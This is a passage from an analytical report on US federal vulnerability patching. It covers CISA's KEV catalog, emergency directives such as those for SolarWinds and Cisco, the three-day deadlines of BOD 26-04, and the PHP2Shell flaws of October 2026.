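Agencies may patch a flaw before CISA lists it, and CISA encourages them to treat its deadlines as an outer limit. Few organizations patch before listing on a large scale. In Qualys's data, organizations patched 12.1 percent of cases before listing in 2025, down from 16.6 percent a year earlier, although the number of early fixes rose by 30 percent to 63.7 million.

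The objection is partly about the catalog's design. CISA lists a flaw because attackers have used it, so even an instant listing could not protect the first victims. The catalog can limit the number of later victims.

### Exploited flaws that CISA does not list

The catalog is also incomplete. The intelligence company Recorded Future counted 161 exploited flaws in the first half of 2025, more than CISA listed in that time, according to Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026). The gap could be much larger, based on CISA's own estimate that attackers had used less than 4 percent of known flaws. More than 160,000 flaws were known in 2021, and 4 percent of that is about 6,400, over four times as many as the catalog held in early 2026. Because 4 percent is an upper limit, the true number is lower, perhaps by a lot.

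CISA answers that evidence of an attack is only one of its conditions for listing a vulnerability, and that organizations should not rely on the catalog alone. Beardsley's *KEVology* also defends the catalog's limits, arguing that its purpose is to help people set priorities, though they often mistake it for a simple list of things to fix. runZero's *Making CISA KEV actionable* adds that the catalog was never a list of the worst vulnerabilities.

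How much a gap in the catalog matters to federal agencies depends on why the flaw is missing. Edwards suspects that CISA leaves out flaws in products that agencies are unlikely to use, such as the game Minecraft. Such omissions do agencies no harm and save them work.

Leaving an exploited flaw out of the catalog is more serious when the reason is that CISA lacks evidence it trusts. The flaw may be on many federal systems, and the most capable attackers are the most likely to leave too little evidence for a listing. Flaws without a fix are also a problem, because CISA can list them only if there is a suitable workaround. Otherwise it warns the public by other means, which does not oblige agencies to act. Agencies could still disconnect the affected systems, as the directive required for listed flaws that they could not patch.

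While BOD 19-02 was in force, it covered some of the public-system flaws missing from the catalog, but not those inside agency networks, which an intruder could use to get further in. Under BOD 26-04, whether a flaw is in the catalog is one of four factors that determine how quickly an agency must act, according to CISA's notice. The others are whether the system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control a successful attack would give them.

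## Emergency directives with deadlines of hours or days

In the GeoServer case, attackers broke into a second server before the KEV deadline had passed. When CISA decides a threat cannot wait two weeks, it can issue an emergency directive, which has its own legal basis. Four of these directives, issued from 2020 to 2025, set deadlines ranging from less than a day to three days. CISA does not appear to have published an on-time rate for any of them. After the 2025 directive, it found that agencies had recorded some devices as patched when they were still vulnerable.

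### When CISA can use the emergency power

Congress granted the power to issue emergency directives in the Cybersecurity Act of 2015, and the SolarWinds order of December 2020 was only the fifth issued under it, according to CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise*. The threshold is somewhat higher than for a BOD because the threat to an agency's information security must be "substantial", although in both cases DHS need only "reasonably" suspect it. CISA can order "any lawful action" in the operation of a system, including one that a contractor runs for the agency. Under Title 44, DHS must also use the least intrusive means possible and keep each order in force for the shortest practicable time.

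| Order | Time since public disclosure | Time to first deadline | Main action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zerologon, September 18, 2020 | 38 days | 3 days | Patch, or remove from the network |
| SolarWinds, December 13, 2020 | Same day | Noon the next day | Disconnect |
| Ivanti, January 31, 2024 | 21 days | 2 days | Disconnect, then rebuild |
| Cisco, September 25, 2025 | Same day | About 34 hours | Search for intruders and patch |

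CISA promised the secretary of homeland security and OMB a status report covering all agencies for each of the Zerologon, Ivanti and Cisco orders, but it does not appear to have released any of the three. In January 2026 it closed ten emergency directives, including those on Zerologon and SolarWinds. CISA said it closed them because agencies had carried out the required actions or BOD 22-01 now covered those actions, according to its statement reproduced in HSToday's *CISA Retires Ten Emergency Directives*. ExecutiveGov reported that some of the requirements had become outdated. The closures therefore do not show when the last agency finished.

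CISA has continued to set deadlines of a few days since then. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported one in October 2026.

### Zerologon: a weekend to patch

Zerologon is a flaw in Netlogon, which Windows networks use to check logins. An attacker who could reach a domain controller, the server that does the checking, could take over every account on the network without a password.

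Microsoft released a patch for the flaw on August 11, 2020. Someone published exploit code in early September, and CISA (2020) assumed that attackers were already exploiting the flaw. On Friday, September 18, CISA ordered agencies to patch every domain controller by 11:59 p.m. on Monday and to take any that they could not patch off the network. *ED 20-04* lists among its reasons that the flaw was still present on federal networks more than 30 days after the patch came out. Patching had been voluntary for the 38 days before the order, because BOD 19-02's deadlines did not apply to systems inside the network, where domain controllers normally sit.

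CISA also planned to escalate faster than usual. Its director would start contacting senior officials at late agencies on October 1, ten days after the deadline. Under BOD 19-02, CISA took about six weeks to escalate an overdue flaw to the official accountable for risk.

Chief information officers had to attest by September 23 that their agencies had patched every affected server. A day later, CISA urged administrators to use a new script that detects unpatched controllers. CISA's *Unpatched Domain Controllers Remain Vulnerable to Netlogon Vulnerability, CVE-2020-1472* (2020) warned that the entire infrastructure remains vulnerable until every controller is updated. Even if CISA had published the share of controllers patched, that figure would therefore be a poor measure of how many agencies were safe.

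### SolarWinds: disconnect by noon

The SolarWinds order had the shortest deadline of the four. Agencies widely used SolarWinds Orion, a program for monitoring networks. Russia's foreign intelligence service had broken into the company as early as January 2019, according to GAO, and hidden a backdoor in versions that SolarWinds released between March and June 2020. Customers installed the backdoor with a routine update.

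CISA (2020) announced the order on the night of Sunday, December 13, the day the compromise became public. Agencies had to disconnect or power down the affected versions immediately. Before doing so, agencies with the necessary skills had to copy the servers' memory so that investigators could look for traces of the intruders. Chief information officers had to confirm by noon on Monday that the affected versions were disconnected or powered down.

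CISA's *ED 21-01* called disconnection the only known remedy. SolarWinds was telling customers at the time to install version 2020.2.1 HF 1, Defense One (2020) reported, but that version was on CISA's list of those to disconnect. CISA also prohibited agencies from installing or reinstalling Orion until it gave permission.

Acting within hours meant relying on incomplete information. The order covered every version from 2019.4 through 2020.2.1 HF1. Five days later, CISA narrowed the list to the five versions that contained the backdoor, so some agencies had disconnected clean servers. Those disconnections probably did little harm compared with leaving a Russian backdoor in place for five more days.

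Getting Orion back took much longer than switching it off. On January 6, 2021, CISA (2021) set new conditions for running the program. All agencies that wanted to use it needed at least version 2020.2.1 HF2, which the National Security Agency had examined and found free of the malicious code. CISA then divided networks by how far the intruders had got:

- Networks that had never run a compromised version could use Orion after upgrading it and tightening its settings.
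- Networks where the backdoor had only sent out its initial signal could rebuild Orion after a forensic investigation had confirmed that nothing else had happened.
- Networks where the intruders had gone further had to keep the affected servers disconnected and consult CISA before rebuilding them.

For this last group, the outage had already lasted more than three weeks. In June 2021, CISA was still helping several of these agencies remove the intruders, according to a GAO passage quoted by House Oversight Democrats (2022). GAO reported in January 2022, 13 months after the order, that the work was still going on. Poor records made the work harder, since six agencies told GAO they had not kept enough data to determine what had happened on their networks.

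By then, agencies had already finished responding to a later emergency, the March 2021 attacks on Microsoft Exchange mail servers. GAO's Jennifer Franks told Federal News Network that all 23 large civilian agencies had carried out the first forensic checks CISA ordered, but she was relying on the agencies' own reports.

### Ivanti: disconnection after the first fix failed

In January 2024, CISA first tried a less drastic remedy. Ivanti, which makes gateways that let employees connect to their office network remotely, disclosed two flaws on January 10, and CISA issued an emergency directive on January 19. Some attackers then found ways around the early protective measures and detection methods. CISA knew of intruders who had covered their tracks so well that Ivanti's device integrity checker was of limited use.

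On Wednesday, January 31, CISA replaced part of its January 19 order with *Supplemental Direction V1*, which gave agencies until 11:59 p.m. on Friday to disconnect every Ivanti Connect Secure and Ivanti Policy Secure product. If CISA had ordered this on January 19 with the same two-day deadline, the devices would have been off the network 12 days earlier, but agencies would have lost remote access while a milder solution still seemed available.

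An agency could reconnect a device after resetting it to factory settings, rebuilding it with a supported software version, and replacing the passwords, keys and certificates that might have been exposed. Unlike with Orion, it did not have to wait for CISA's permission. Agencies also had to assume that attackers had compromised the user accounts associated with the gateways, and to reset those accounts' passwords twice by March 1.

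Officials had identified about 15 agencies that used the Ivanti products, according to Government Executive's *Agencies must disconnect all exposed Ivanti products by Friday, cyber officials say* (2024). Disconnecting those products was a much smaller job than patching domain controllers across the government. CISA required status reports on February 5 and March 1 but does not appear to have published how many agencies disconnected on time.

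### The Cisco order of September 2025

The 2025 order covered Cisco's Adaptive Security Appliance (ASA), a firewall that BOD 16-02 had covered nine years earlier, and the newer Firepower line. Attackers were exploiting two previously unpatched flaws. They could take over a firewall without a password and alter the read-only memory that starts it, which preserved their access through reboots and software upgrades. Cisco believed the attackers had been able to do this since at least 2024. They also disabled logging and crashed some devices to prevent diagnosis, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

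Cisco released its patches on September 25, and CISA issued its order the same day. CISA (2025) sent out its bulletin at 2:21 p.m., which left 33 hours and 38 minutes until the first deadline. CISA's *ED 25-03* set out these steps:

1. Agencies had to identify all their ASA and Firepower devices immediately.
2. By 11:59 p.m. on September 26, they had to copy the memory of every public-facing ASA hardware device and send it to CISA for analysis.
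3. If the analysis showed an intrusion, they had to disconnect the device at once but leave it switched on, and report the incident.
4. If it showed none, the next step depended on the device's age. Agencies had to disconnect models permanently by September 30 if Cisco's support ended by that date. Models with support until August 2026 could stay, but agencies had to install the patches by September 26.
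5. Virtual ASA firewalls and Firepower Threat Defense devices also needed the patches by September 26, but agencies did not have to copy their memory.
6. By October 2, agencies had to send CISA a complete inventory of the devices and what they had done with each.

The order included an exception for old devices that were critical to an agency's mission. The agency could keep such a device if it installed the latest updates by September 26, explained the need to CISA and planned for the device's retirement. CISA has not said how many devices stayed in use under the exception.

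### Devices wrongly recorded as patched

On November 12, 47 days after the patching deadline, CISA announced that its staff had reviewed agencies' inventories and found devices marked "patched" that were still running vulnerable versions of the software. Attackers were exploiting these versions at federal agencies, according to CISA guidance quoted in Help Net Security's *"Patched" but still exposed*.

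The mistakes appear to have been honest. CISA's *Implementation Guidance for Emergency Directive on Cisco ASA and Firepower Device Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes organizations that believed they had applied the necessary updates but had not reached the minimum version. SecurityWeek reported that some agencies could not find the latest software for their devices, so CISA published a list of the minimum versions. The guidance also clarified that agencies had to update all their devices, not only those facing the internet, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases Implementation Guidance for Emergency Directive 25-03* (2025). CISA could have included both points in the original order. Agencies had a day and a half to patch, which left little time to discover that they had picked the wrong version.

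CISA did not say how many devices or agencies were involved, so the error rate is unknown, but the case gives reason to doubt other self-reported results. CISA could catch these errors because the agencies' data evidently showed which software each device was running as well as whether staff considered it patched. The Zerologon and SolarWinds orders required a chief information officer's statement that the work was complete, which gives CISA much less to check. CISA promised to validate the Zerologon reports but has not published what it found.

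Even a detailed inventory cannot reveal a device that the agency forgot to list, or one for which staff entered the wrong version. Such errors bias the completion rate upward, because a device wrongly marked as patched counts as complete and the agency has no reason to look at it again. The 2025 errors are stronger evidence against self-reports than the missing paperwork that GAO found for the 2016 order, because CISA confirmed that the devices were still vulnerable.

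### Intruders who survived the patch

Installing the correct patch did not always keep attackers out. On April 23, 2026, seven months after the order, CISA (2026) and its British counterpart published an analysis of Firestarter, a backdoor for Cisco firewalls. Attackers had got in through the same two flaws. The backdoor could survive software updates and reboots, so they could return to a patched device without exploiting the flaws again.

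CISA had found Firestarter on a civilian agency's Firepower device after continuous network monitoring showed suspicious connections, according to CyberScoop. The agency's compliance report was very unlikely to reveal it, because in September CISA had required memory copies only from public-facing ASA hardware. CISA said then that Secure Boot, a built-in check on Firepower devices, would detect the tampering known at the time. HSToday's *CISA Warns of FIRESTARTER Malware Targeting Cisco ASA Firewall Products* reports CISA's warning that patching did not necessarily remove an intruder already inside.

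CISA updated the order the same day, giving agencies about 36 hours for the first steps. SecurityWeek reported that they had until the end of April 24 to submit memory copies from a range of Firepower and Secure Firewall models and install any missing patches, and then until April 30 to perform a hard reset. FedRAMP specified in its notice to cloud providers that a hard reset meant physically unplugging the device, so someone had to be at each firewall.

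Some devices could not be patched by the deadline. Officials said on a call with CISA that one version of the Firepower software had no fix yet, according to notes published by the State of Oregon (2026). Cisco planned to release one on April 30, six days after the deadline.

Later directives have put more weight on evidence. An emergency directive in early 2026 on Cisco SD-WAN, which manages connections between an organization's sites, required agencies to store the devices' logs elsewhere, search for intruders and rebuild the system if an attacker had gained full control. Storing logs elsewhere prevents an intruder who disables logging on a device from erasing the records already copied. The directive's deadlines ran until March 23, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Issues Emergency Directive Over Exploited Cisco SD-WAN Flaws*.

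### Why disconnecting can be faster than patching

Disconnecting a device takes fewer steps than patching it. An agency can't patch a device until the manufacturer releases a fix that works. Staff then have to find the right version, test it, schedule an outage, install it and check the result. Even finding the right version can go wrong, as the Cisco case shows. To disconnect a device, staff only need to know where it is and have permission to cut its connection. They don't have to wait for the manufacturer or understand the flaw. Disconnection is also easier to verify, since a device that is off the network no longer responds.

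Disconnection can help when a patch would not, as with Orion, where the updates themselves had carried the backdoor. But it does not remove an intruder who has already moved to other systems, so the SolarWinds and Ivanti orders also required agencies to search for intruders and change passwords. Switching a device off, rather than only disconnecting it, erases its memory and any evidence there, which is why CISA told agencies to leave compromised Cisco firewalls running.

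How much service an agency loses depends on what the disconnected product does. Agencies that disconnected Orion lost one of their main tools for monitoring their networks while they were looking for Russian intruders. CISA acknowledged this in January 2021, when it told agencies to weigh the risks of running Orion against its value for network visibility. When an agency disconnected its Ivanti gateway, employees outside the office could not connect to its network unless it had another remote-access system.

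A firewall is harder to do without, because the systems behind it may lose their connection to the outside. When someone on the April 2026 call asked about the hard resets, CISA advised taking the firewalls down one at a time, according to the State of Oregon. An office with only one firewall could still lose its outside connection during the reset.

Domain controllers are an even harder case. The Zerologon order required agencies to remove any that they could not patch, which was feasible as long as other controllers still worked, because an agency that removed all of them would have locked out its own employees.

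## The three-day patching rule of 2026

Emergency directives set deadlines of a few days for one product at a time. On June 10, 2026, CISA made such deadlines part of routine patching with BOD 26-04, which replaced BOD 19-02 and BOD 22-01. Agencies get three days to fix the most dangerous flaws, 14 or 60 days for less urgent ones, and until a system's next major upgrade for the least urgent. They have until December 7, 2026, to start meeting all these deadlines, so there is no compliance record for the full set yet. The best early test is a pair of flaws in the programming language PHP in October 2026. Agencies had to fix them within eight days of the patches' release, but CISA does not appear to have published how many did.

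### Origins in the response to AI

President Trump had signed an executive order on AI the week before, and CISA said the directive reflected the order's priorities, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* reports that the order encourages developers to submit powerful new models for a 30-day government review before release. Both the review and the directive address the worry that new models can find weaknesses in computer networks much faster than people can.

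*US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) notes that Reuters had reported in May, before the directive was issued, that officials were considering a three-day deadline. Chris Butera, CISA's acting executive assistant director for cybersecurity, called the directive "an initial step" against the growing abilities of AI models. He argued that defenders could not take weeks to patch systems that attackers can exploit automatically and in large numbers.

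### The four questions

An agency works out its deadline by answering four questions defined in *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide from CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University.

1. Is the system publicly exposed? It is if strangers can reach it over the internet or another public network, wherever the machine is.
2. Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
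3. Can attackers automate the attack? They must be able to automate four steps reliably: finding targets, preparing the attack, delivering it and exploiting the flaw.
4. Does a successful attack give partial or total control? Control is total if the attacker can make the software do anything or can read all the information on the system. It is partial if the attacker gains only limited control or information, or has only a small chance of taking over completely.

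The first answer depends on the agency's own network. The other three are the same for everyone, and CISA publishes them through services such as Vulnrichment, which adds CISA's assessments to public vulnerability records, according to the agency's *BOD 26-04* (2026).

### The deadlines

The four questions have 16 possible combinations of answers. The table gives the deadline for each.

| Publicly exposed? | Automatable? | Control | Deadline if not in the KEV catalog | Deadline if in the KEV catalog |
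|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days, with intrusion check |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days, with intrusion check |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days, with intrusion check |

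Butera told reporters that agencies must fix a flaw within three days if it has at least three of the four attributes. This rule matches the table exactly if total control counts as an attribute and partial control does not. Any other flaw in the catalog has a 14-day deadline. For unlisted flaws with fewer than three attributes, the deadline depends mostly on exposure. Those with two attributes get 14 days if one of them is exposure and 60 days otherwise.

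"Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild of the system, which could be years away. An agency must still keep track of such a flaw, because the deadline becomes 14 days if CISA lists it.

The directive tightens some of the old deadlines and loosens others. Agencies now have at most 14 days to fix any listed flaw, whereas they used to have six months for those with CVE numbers from before 2021. They also have 60 days to fix unlisted flaws inside their networks if attackers can automate attacks on them. These flaws had no general deadline before. But the deadline for a high-severity flaw on a public system has risen from 30 days to 60 if the flaw is unlisted, hard to exploit automatically and gives attackers only partial control.

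### One flaw's path through the table

In August 2026, CISA listed CVE-2026-8452, a flaw in Citrix NetScaler devices, which handle remote logins and direct traffic to an organization's servers. The flaw lets an attacker run code on the device without logging in. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), the flaw is publicly exposed, attacks on it can be automated, and it gives attackers total control, and agencies had three days to fix it.

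The deadlines are meant to shift as facts change, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, a blog post by lawyers at Covington. For example, an agency that takes a device off the public internet changes its answer to the first question. The table below shows how this affects the deadline for the NetScaler flaw and for a hypothetical version that attackers could not exploit automatically.

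| Flaw and location of the device | Before listing | After listing |
|---|---|---|
| NetScaler flaw, on the internet | 3 days | 3 days, with intrusion check |
| NetScaler flaw, off the internet | 60 days | 3 days, with intrusion check |
| Version that cannot be automated, on the internet | 14 days | 3 days, with intrusion check |
| Version that cannot be automated, off the internet | Next upgrade | 14 days |

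Before CISA listed the flaw, taking the device off the internet would have given the agency 57 more days to patch it. After the listing, it would have given no extra time. An intruder already inside the network could still run the automated attack against the device. Satter lists removal from the internet as one way to comply, along with fixing or disabling the product, but according to the table, removal is not enough for a flaw like this one if the device stays on the internal network.

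CISA gave agencies two weeks to patch CVE-2015-3246, a flaw in the Linux component libuser, because an attacker can use it only after getting onto the machine some other way. Agencies had three days to patch a 2019 flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database that attackers can exploit remotely. Under BOD 22-01's defaults, they would have had six months for both.

The deadline can depend heavily on the accuracy of an agency's records. An unlisted flaw that is automatable and gives an attacker total control must be fixed within three days on a public server and 60 days on an internal one. A public server wrongly recorded as internal would therefore get 60 days instead of three. This is probably why the directive also requires agencies to continuously identify and tag their exposed systems. Agencies do make such recordkeeping errors, as the Interior Department's unlisted websites showed.

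### Checking for intruders

Agencies must check a system for signs of a break-in, which CISA calls forensic triage, when the flaw is in the catalog, gives an attacker total control, and is either automatable or on a publicly exposed system. The check is required because a patch generally does not remove an intruder, according to a CISA press release quoted in The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities*. The Firestarter backdoor had illustrated this two months earlier.

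The implementation guidance recommends a schedule that starts when CISA lists the flaw. Inside Privacy summarizes it as follows:

| Hours after listing | Recommended step |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Decide whether the flaw requires a triage, call in the response team, and set up communications that do not depend on the affected systems |
| 2 to 24 | Copy data that would disappear when the machine is switched off, then install critical patches |
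| 6 to 24 | Begin to contain the affected systems without destroying evidence or alerting the attacker |
| 24 to 48 | Look for unauthorized access, movement to other systems, backdoors and stolen data |
| 48 to 72 | Write a report with a timeline, findings and next steps |

An agency that follows this schedule will install its patches on the first day, two days before the deadline. It will also need people with forensic skills at short notice, including on weekends, since the three days are calendar days, according to Satter. Butera acknowledged that the triage would be new to some agencies and said CISA could help with the analysis.

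Agencies do not have to check for intruders if CISA has not listed the flaw, even when it has a three-day deadline. This reduces their workload, but attackers may have used the flaw before anyone noticed. If CISA lists it later, the agency will have to look for intruders on a machine it may already have patched, after some of the evidence has gone.

### CISA's trial at one large agency

Before issuing the directive, CISA applied the table to the flaws at a large civilian agency it has not named. Only 1 percent fell into the three-day tier, and agency staff could have deferred more than 60 percent until the next upgrade. The rest, less than 39 percent, would have had deadlines of 14 or 60 days.

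The trial is the main evidence for CISA's view that agencies can meet the deadline. If staff can postpone most of their patching, they should have time to apply the urgent patches quickly. Nextgov reports that officials hope the directive "will not require additional work" for agencies. Butera said CISA had discussed the new deadlines with a few agencies in advance.

One percent could still mean many urgent fixes. CISA did not publish the total number of "vulnerability instances" it counted, and a flaw on 500 machines presumably counts as 500 instances. As a rough guide, if 1 percent of the 15 million severe vulnerabilities Easterly counted for fiscal year 2023 had needed a fix within three days, agencies would have had 150,000 urgent cases that year, or about 410 a day across the government. The true share would probably be higher, since Easterly counted only severe flaws. But one automatic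 update can close thousands of cases at once.

Agencies may save less time by deferring flaws than one would expect from the 60 percent figure. They can leave a flaw until the next upgrade only if it is unlisted, on an internal system and hard to exploit automatically. The old directives set no deadline for such flaws, so agencies that were already leaving them alone will save no time. Deferring a flaw also saves little time when the same update fixes an urgent one.

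The trial's result is also an average, but urgent work comes in bursts. When a flaw appears in a widely used product, an agency may have to patch all its public servers within the same three days, regardless of the share over the whole year.

### Can agencies patch in three days?

Asked whether the deadline was realistic, Butera said CISA had chosen three days over 24 hours because it was fast but agencies could still meet it. He held this view despite large cuts to agencies' budgets and staff under the Trump administration, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*.

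Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalog, wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could currently patch in three days. He also expected three-day deadlines to be frequent. His objection carries some weight because he worked with the agencies that must now comply, though his current employer sells security products.

Erik Nost, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said in TechTarget's *What CISA's new remediation directive means for CISOs* that typically only large agencies and companies have the resources to meet the new deadlines. He expects smaller agencies to struggle. Theresa Lanowitz of Omdia, another research firm, agreed that some organizations might not keep up and suggested hiring outside help. CISA's trial took place at a large agency, so it doesn't show whether smaller ones can meet the deadlines.

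Lawyers at Wiley called the timelines "bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*. They noted that a three-day deadline assumes that a fix already exists and works on the affected system. Under CISA's guidance, the available patch is the default remedy, and agencies should contact CISA if they would have severe difficulty installing it. According to Wiley, the guidance does not address flaws that have no patch.

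Past results support the skeptics. Even in the best years of the 2015 order, the median time to fix a critical flaw was twice the new limit, and in Bitsight's data agencies missed nearly half of their one-week deadlines for critical listed flaws. These figures do not prove that three days is impossible, because staff with 30 days to fix a flaw have less reason to hurry. The missed one-week deadlines are stronger evidence, since those flaws were already urgent. Agencies will probably miss many three-day deadlines at first unless they change how they patch or disconnect more systems.

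Early evidence also supports Beardsley's guess about frequency. Lee (2026) reports in *Weekly Security Brief* that CISA listed eight flaws from October 26 to 29. At least five had three-day deadlines: two in PHP and one each in the Linux kernel, Cisco firewalls and the programming platform GitLab. A flaw in VMware's ESX, which runs virtual machines, got 14 days. CISA listed the Cisco and GitLab flaws on a Thursday, so the fixes were due on Sunday.

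If five in eight listings typically carried a three-day deadline, the recent pace of about 19 listings a month would bring about 12 such deadlines. However, one busy week is a poor basis for a forecast, and few agencies use every affected product. The result is still compatible with CISA's 1 percent figure, because the trial covered every flaw on the agency's systems, and few of those are likely to be in the catalog.

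### Readiness for December 7

The directive immediately required agencies to set up a process for fixing listed flaws. It gave them 60 days, until August 9, to update their procedures for other flaws, and 180 days, until December 7, to meet the full table of deadlines. CISA was attaching three-day deadlines to listed flaws well before December.

As of early December, CISA does not appear to have published any figures on how many agencies are ready. It is also unclear whether agencies have the information they need. CISA promises in the directive to answer three of the four questions for every CVE number, but VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploited flaws, found assessments of automation and impact for only 45.8 percent of them. VulnCheck's count may include many old or obscure flaws that are rare at agencies, so the gap could matter less in practice.

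Agencies have to make their own assessments where these are missing. The deadline for an unlisted flaw on a public server may be three, 14 or 60 days depending on those two answers, and staff under pressure have an incentive to choose the milder ones. FedRAMP closed this loophole for cloud providers by requiring them to assume that attackers can automate a flaw unless they have evidence otherwise. BOD 26-04 has no such rule for agencies.

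It is also unclear how closely CISA will check agencies' work. *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Denis Calderone, chief technology officer of the security company Suzu Labs, asked who would make sure agencies assess risk properly instead of ticking boxes, given the deep cuts to CISA's budget and workforce. CISA's scanner can detect a late fix on a public server, but it can't detect an agency's mistaken risk assessment of an internal one. For internal systems, CISA depends on the CDM dashboard, which has data quality problems.

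CISA revoked BOD 19-02 in June, six months before agencies had to meet the new timelines in full. During those months, agencies seem to have had no binding deadline for fixing a critical flaw on a public server unless CISA listed it.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP runs more than 70 percent of websites, by some estimates. In October 2026, its developers fixed two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. The timeline draws on *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now* (gHale, 2026), *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026), and *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (Constantin, 2026).

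| Date | Days since the patches | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, October 21 | 0 | PHP releases the patches; CISA urges everyone to install them and has seen no exploitation |
| Thursday, October 22 | 1 | Officials in several countries know of no confirmed break-ins |
| Saturday, October 24 | 3 | Attackers run commands on decoy servers |
| Sunday, October 25 | 4 | Several experts have found ways to exploit the flaws |
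| Monday, October 26 | 5 | CISA lists both flaws |
| Thursday, October 29 | 8 | Federal deadline |

Unsuccessful attacks began before Saturday. On October 27, Jones (2026) wrote in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* that hackers had been trying for more than a week, which would put the first attempts before the patches. This seems to conflict with CISA's statement of October 21, although CISA may not have seen the attempts by then. Two security companies, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks, announced successful attacks and then withdrew the claims.

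The best evidence that attacks succeeded came from Adel Karimi, who leads threat detection at the AI company Perplexity and runs decoy servers to attract attackers. On October 24, three of these servers recorded 35 commands from attackers using one of the two flaws. Karimi cautioned that his servers' setup made the attack easier, so the result does not show how well it would work elsewhere. The mass attacks many people feared had not happened by October 27, according to *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026).

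The new rule's three-day deadline fell at least a week earlier than the deadlines under the old two-week default and BOD 19-02. The two-week default would have given agencies until November 9, 19 days after the patches were released. BOD 19-02 would have given them 15 days from detection to fix a critical flaw on a public server, or until November 5 at the earliest. The three-day deadline still fell five days after attackers had successfully attacked Karimi's servers.

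Most of the eight days passed before CISA listed the flaws. Failed attacks are enough for a listing, and companies were reporting thousands of them, so CISA did not have to wait for a successful one. CISA declined to describe the evidence behind its decision, so it is hard to judge whether it could have listed the flaws sooner.

If the full table had already been in force, agencies might have had a three-day deadline even without the listing, because the table gives three days for an unlisted flaw on a public server if it is automatable and gives total control. Counted from the patches, that deadline would have been October 24, the day of the first confirmed success. If CISA had judged that attackers could not reliably automate the attack, the deadline would have been November 4, and the listing would still have shortened it by six days. Karimi's warning about his setup suggests that this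 judgment would have been hard to make.

CISA does not appear to have released any results for the October 29 deadline, so no one outside the government can say how well agencies did. Greig reported that it was unclear how many federal systems use PHP. The security company Dream claimed that attackers had used a separate chain of flaws to take over 25 servers, including some linked to the US government. This is one company's account, and federal civilian agencies may not have run any of those servers.

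The nearest substitute is a worldwide count by Censys, which scans the internet. By October 27, after six days, more than 10 million of 42 million public PHP services had the patch, or about 24 percent. Agencies may have done better because they had an order to follow and could take systems offline if they couldn't patch them, as CISA advised. Some agencies probably run versions of PHP too old to update, and taking those systems offline may be the only quick remedy.

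CISA listed the PHP flaws more quickly than the NetScaler flaw. Citrix reportedly released a patch for the NetScaler flaw on June 30, and CISA reportedly listed the flaw on August 26. If those dates are right, the listing came 57 days after the patch and the federal deadline 60 days after it, although agencies had the same three days once the flaw was listed. An agency could have left the device unpatched for almost two months without missing a deadline, because BOD 19-02 no longer applied and the new timelines were not yet fully in force. From December 7, a flaw like this one will have a three-day deadline even if CISA has not listed it. But the catalog will not show a due date for an unlisted flaw, so agencies will have to notice the patch and work out the deadline themselves.

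## What made agencies fast or slow, and how much the directives caused

Agencies usually fixed a critical flaw on a public server within a few weeks, but they needed about nine months to set the strictest email protection on half of their domains, and two years to secure their firewalls and routers. The kind of work explains much of the difference. It is hard to tell how much of the progress would have happened without the directives. The best evidence that they mattered is that agencies required to comply moved far ahead on email protection of the defense and intelligence agencies that were exempt.

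### The cases compared

In the table, time runs from a flaw's detection for BOD 15-01 and BOD 19-02, from its listing for BOD 22-01, from DHS's assessment report for BOD 18-02, and from the date of the order for the rest.

| Order | Work required | Deadline | Done by the deadline | About half done | Nearly all done | Checked from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOD 15-01 | Fix critical flaws on public systems | 30 days | 69% over four years | 6 to 16 days | Unknown | Yes |
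| BOD 16-02 | Patch or replace firewalls and routers | 45 days | Unknown; 5 of 12 sampled agencies finished | 6 months | 2 years | No |
| BOD 17-01 | Remove Kaspersky software | 90 days to start | No deadline for finishing | Unknown | 7 months | No |
| BOD 18-01, email | Set DMARC to "reject" | 1 year | 57% to 74% of domains | 9 months | Unknown | Yes |
| BOD 18-01, web | Enforce HTTPS | 120 days | About 51% of sites | 4 months, or 32 from OMB's 2015 order | Unknown | Yes |
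| BOD 18-02 | Repair high value assets | 30 days, or file a plan | 18% fixed | Unknown | Unknown | Weaknesses yes, repairs no |
| BOD 19-02 | Fix critical and high-severity flaws on public systems | 15 or 30 days | 75% in fiscal year 2020 | Under 30 days | Unknown | Yes |
| BOD 22-01 | Fix or disconnect listed flaws | 1 week to 6 months | 54% of critical flaws due in a week | About a week for those flaws | Unknown | Partly |
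| Four emergency directives | Patch, disconnect or search for intruders | Hours to 3 days | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Mostly no |
| BOD 26-02 | Remove unsupported edge devices | 12 to 18 months | Not yet due | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| BOD 26-04 | Fix flaws by risk | 3 days to next upgrade | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Partly |

Only BOD 16-02 and BOD 17-01 have a known date by which agencies had done nearly all the work, and both dates come from the agencies' own reports. CISA could determine such dates for several of the other directives from its scans, but it does not appear to have published any.

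### Patches, settings and hardware

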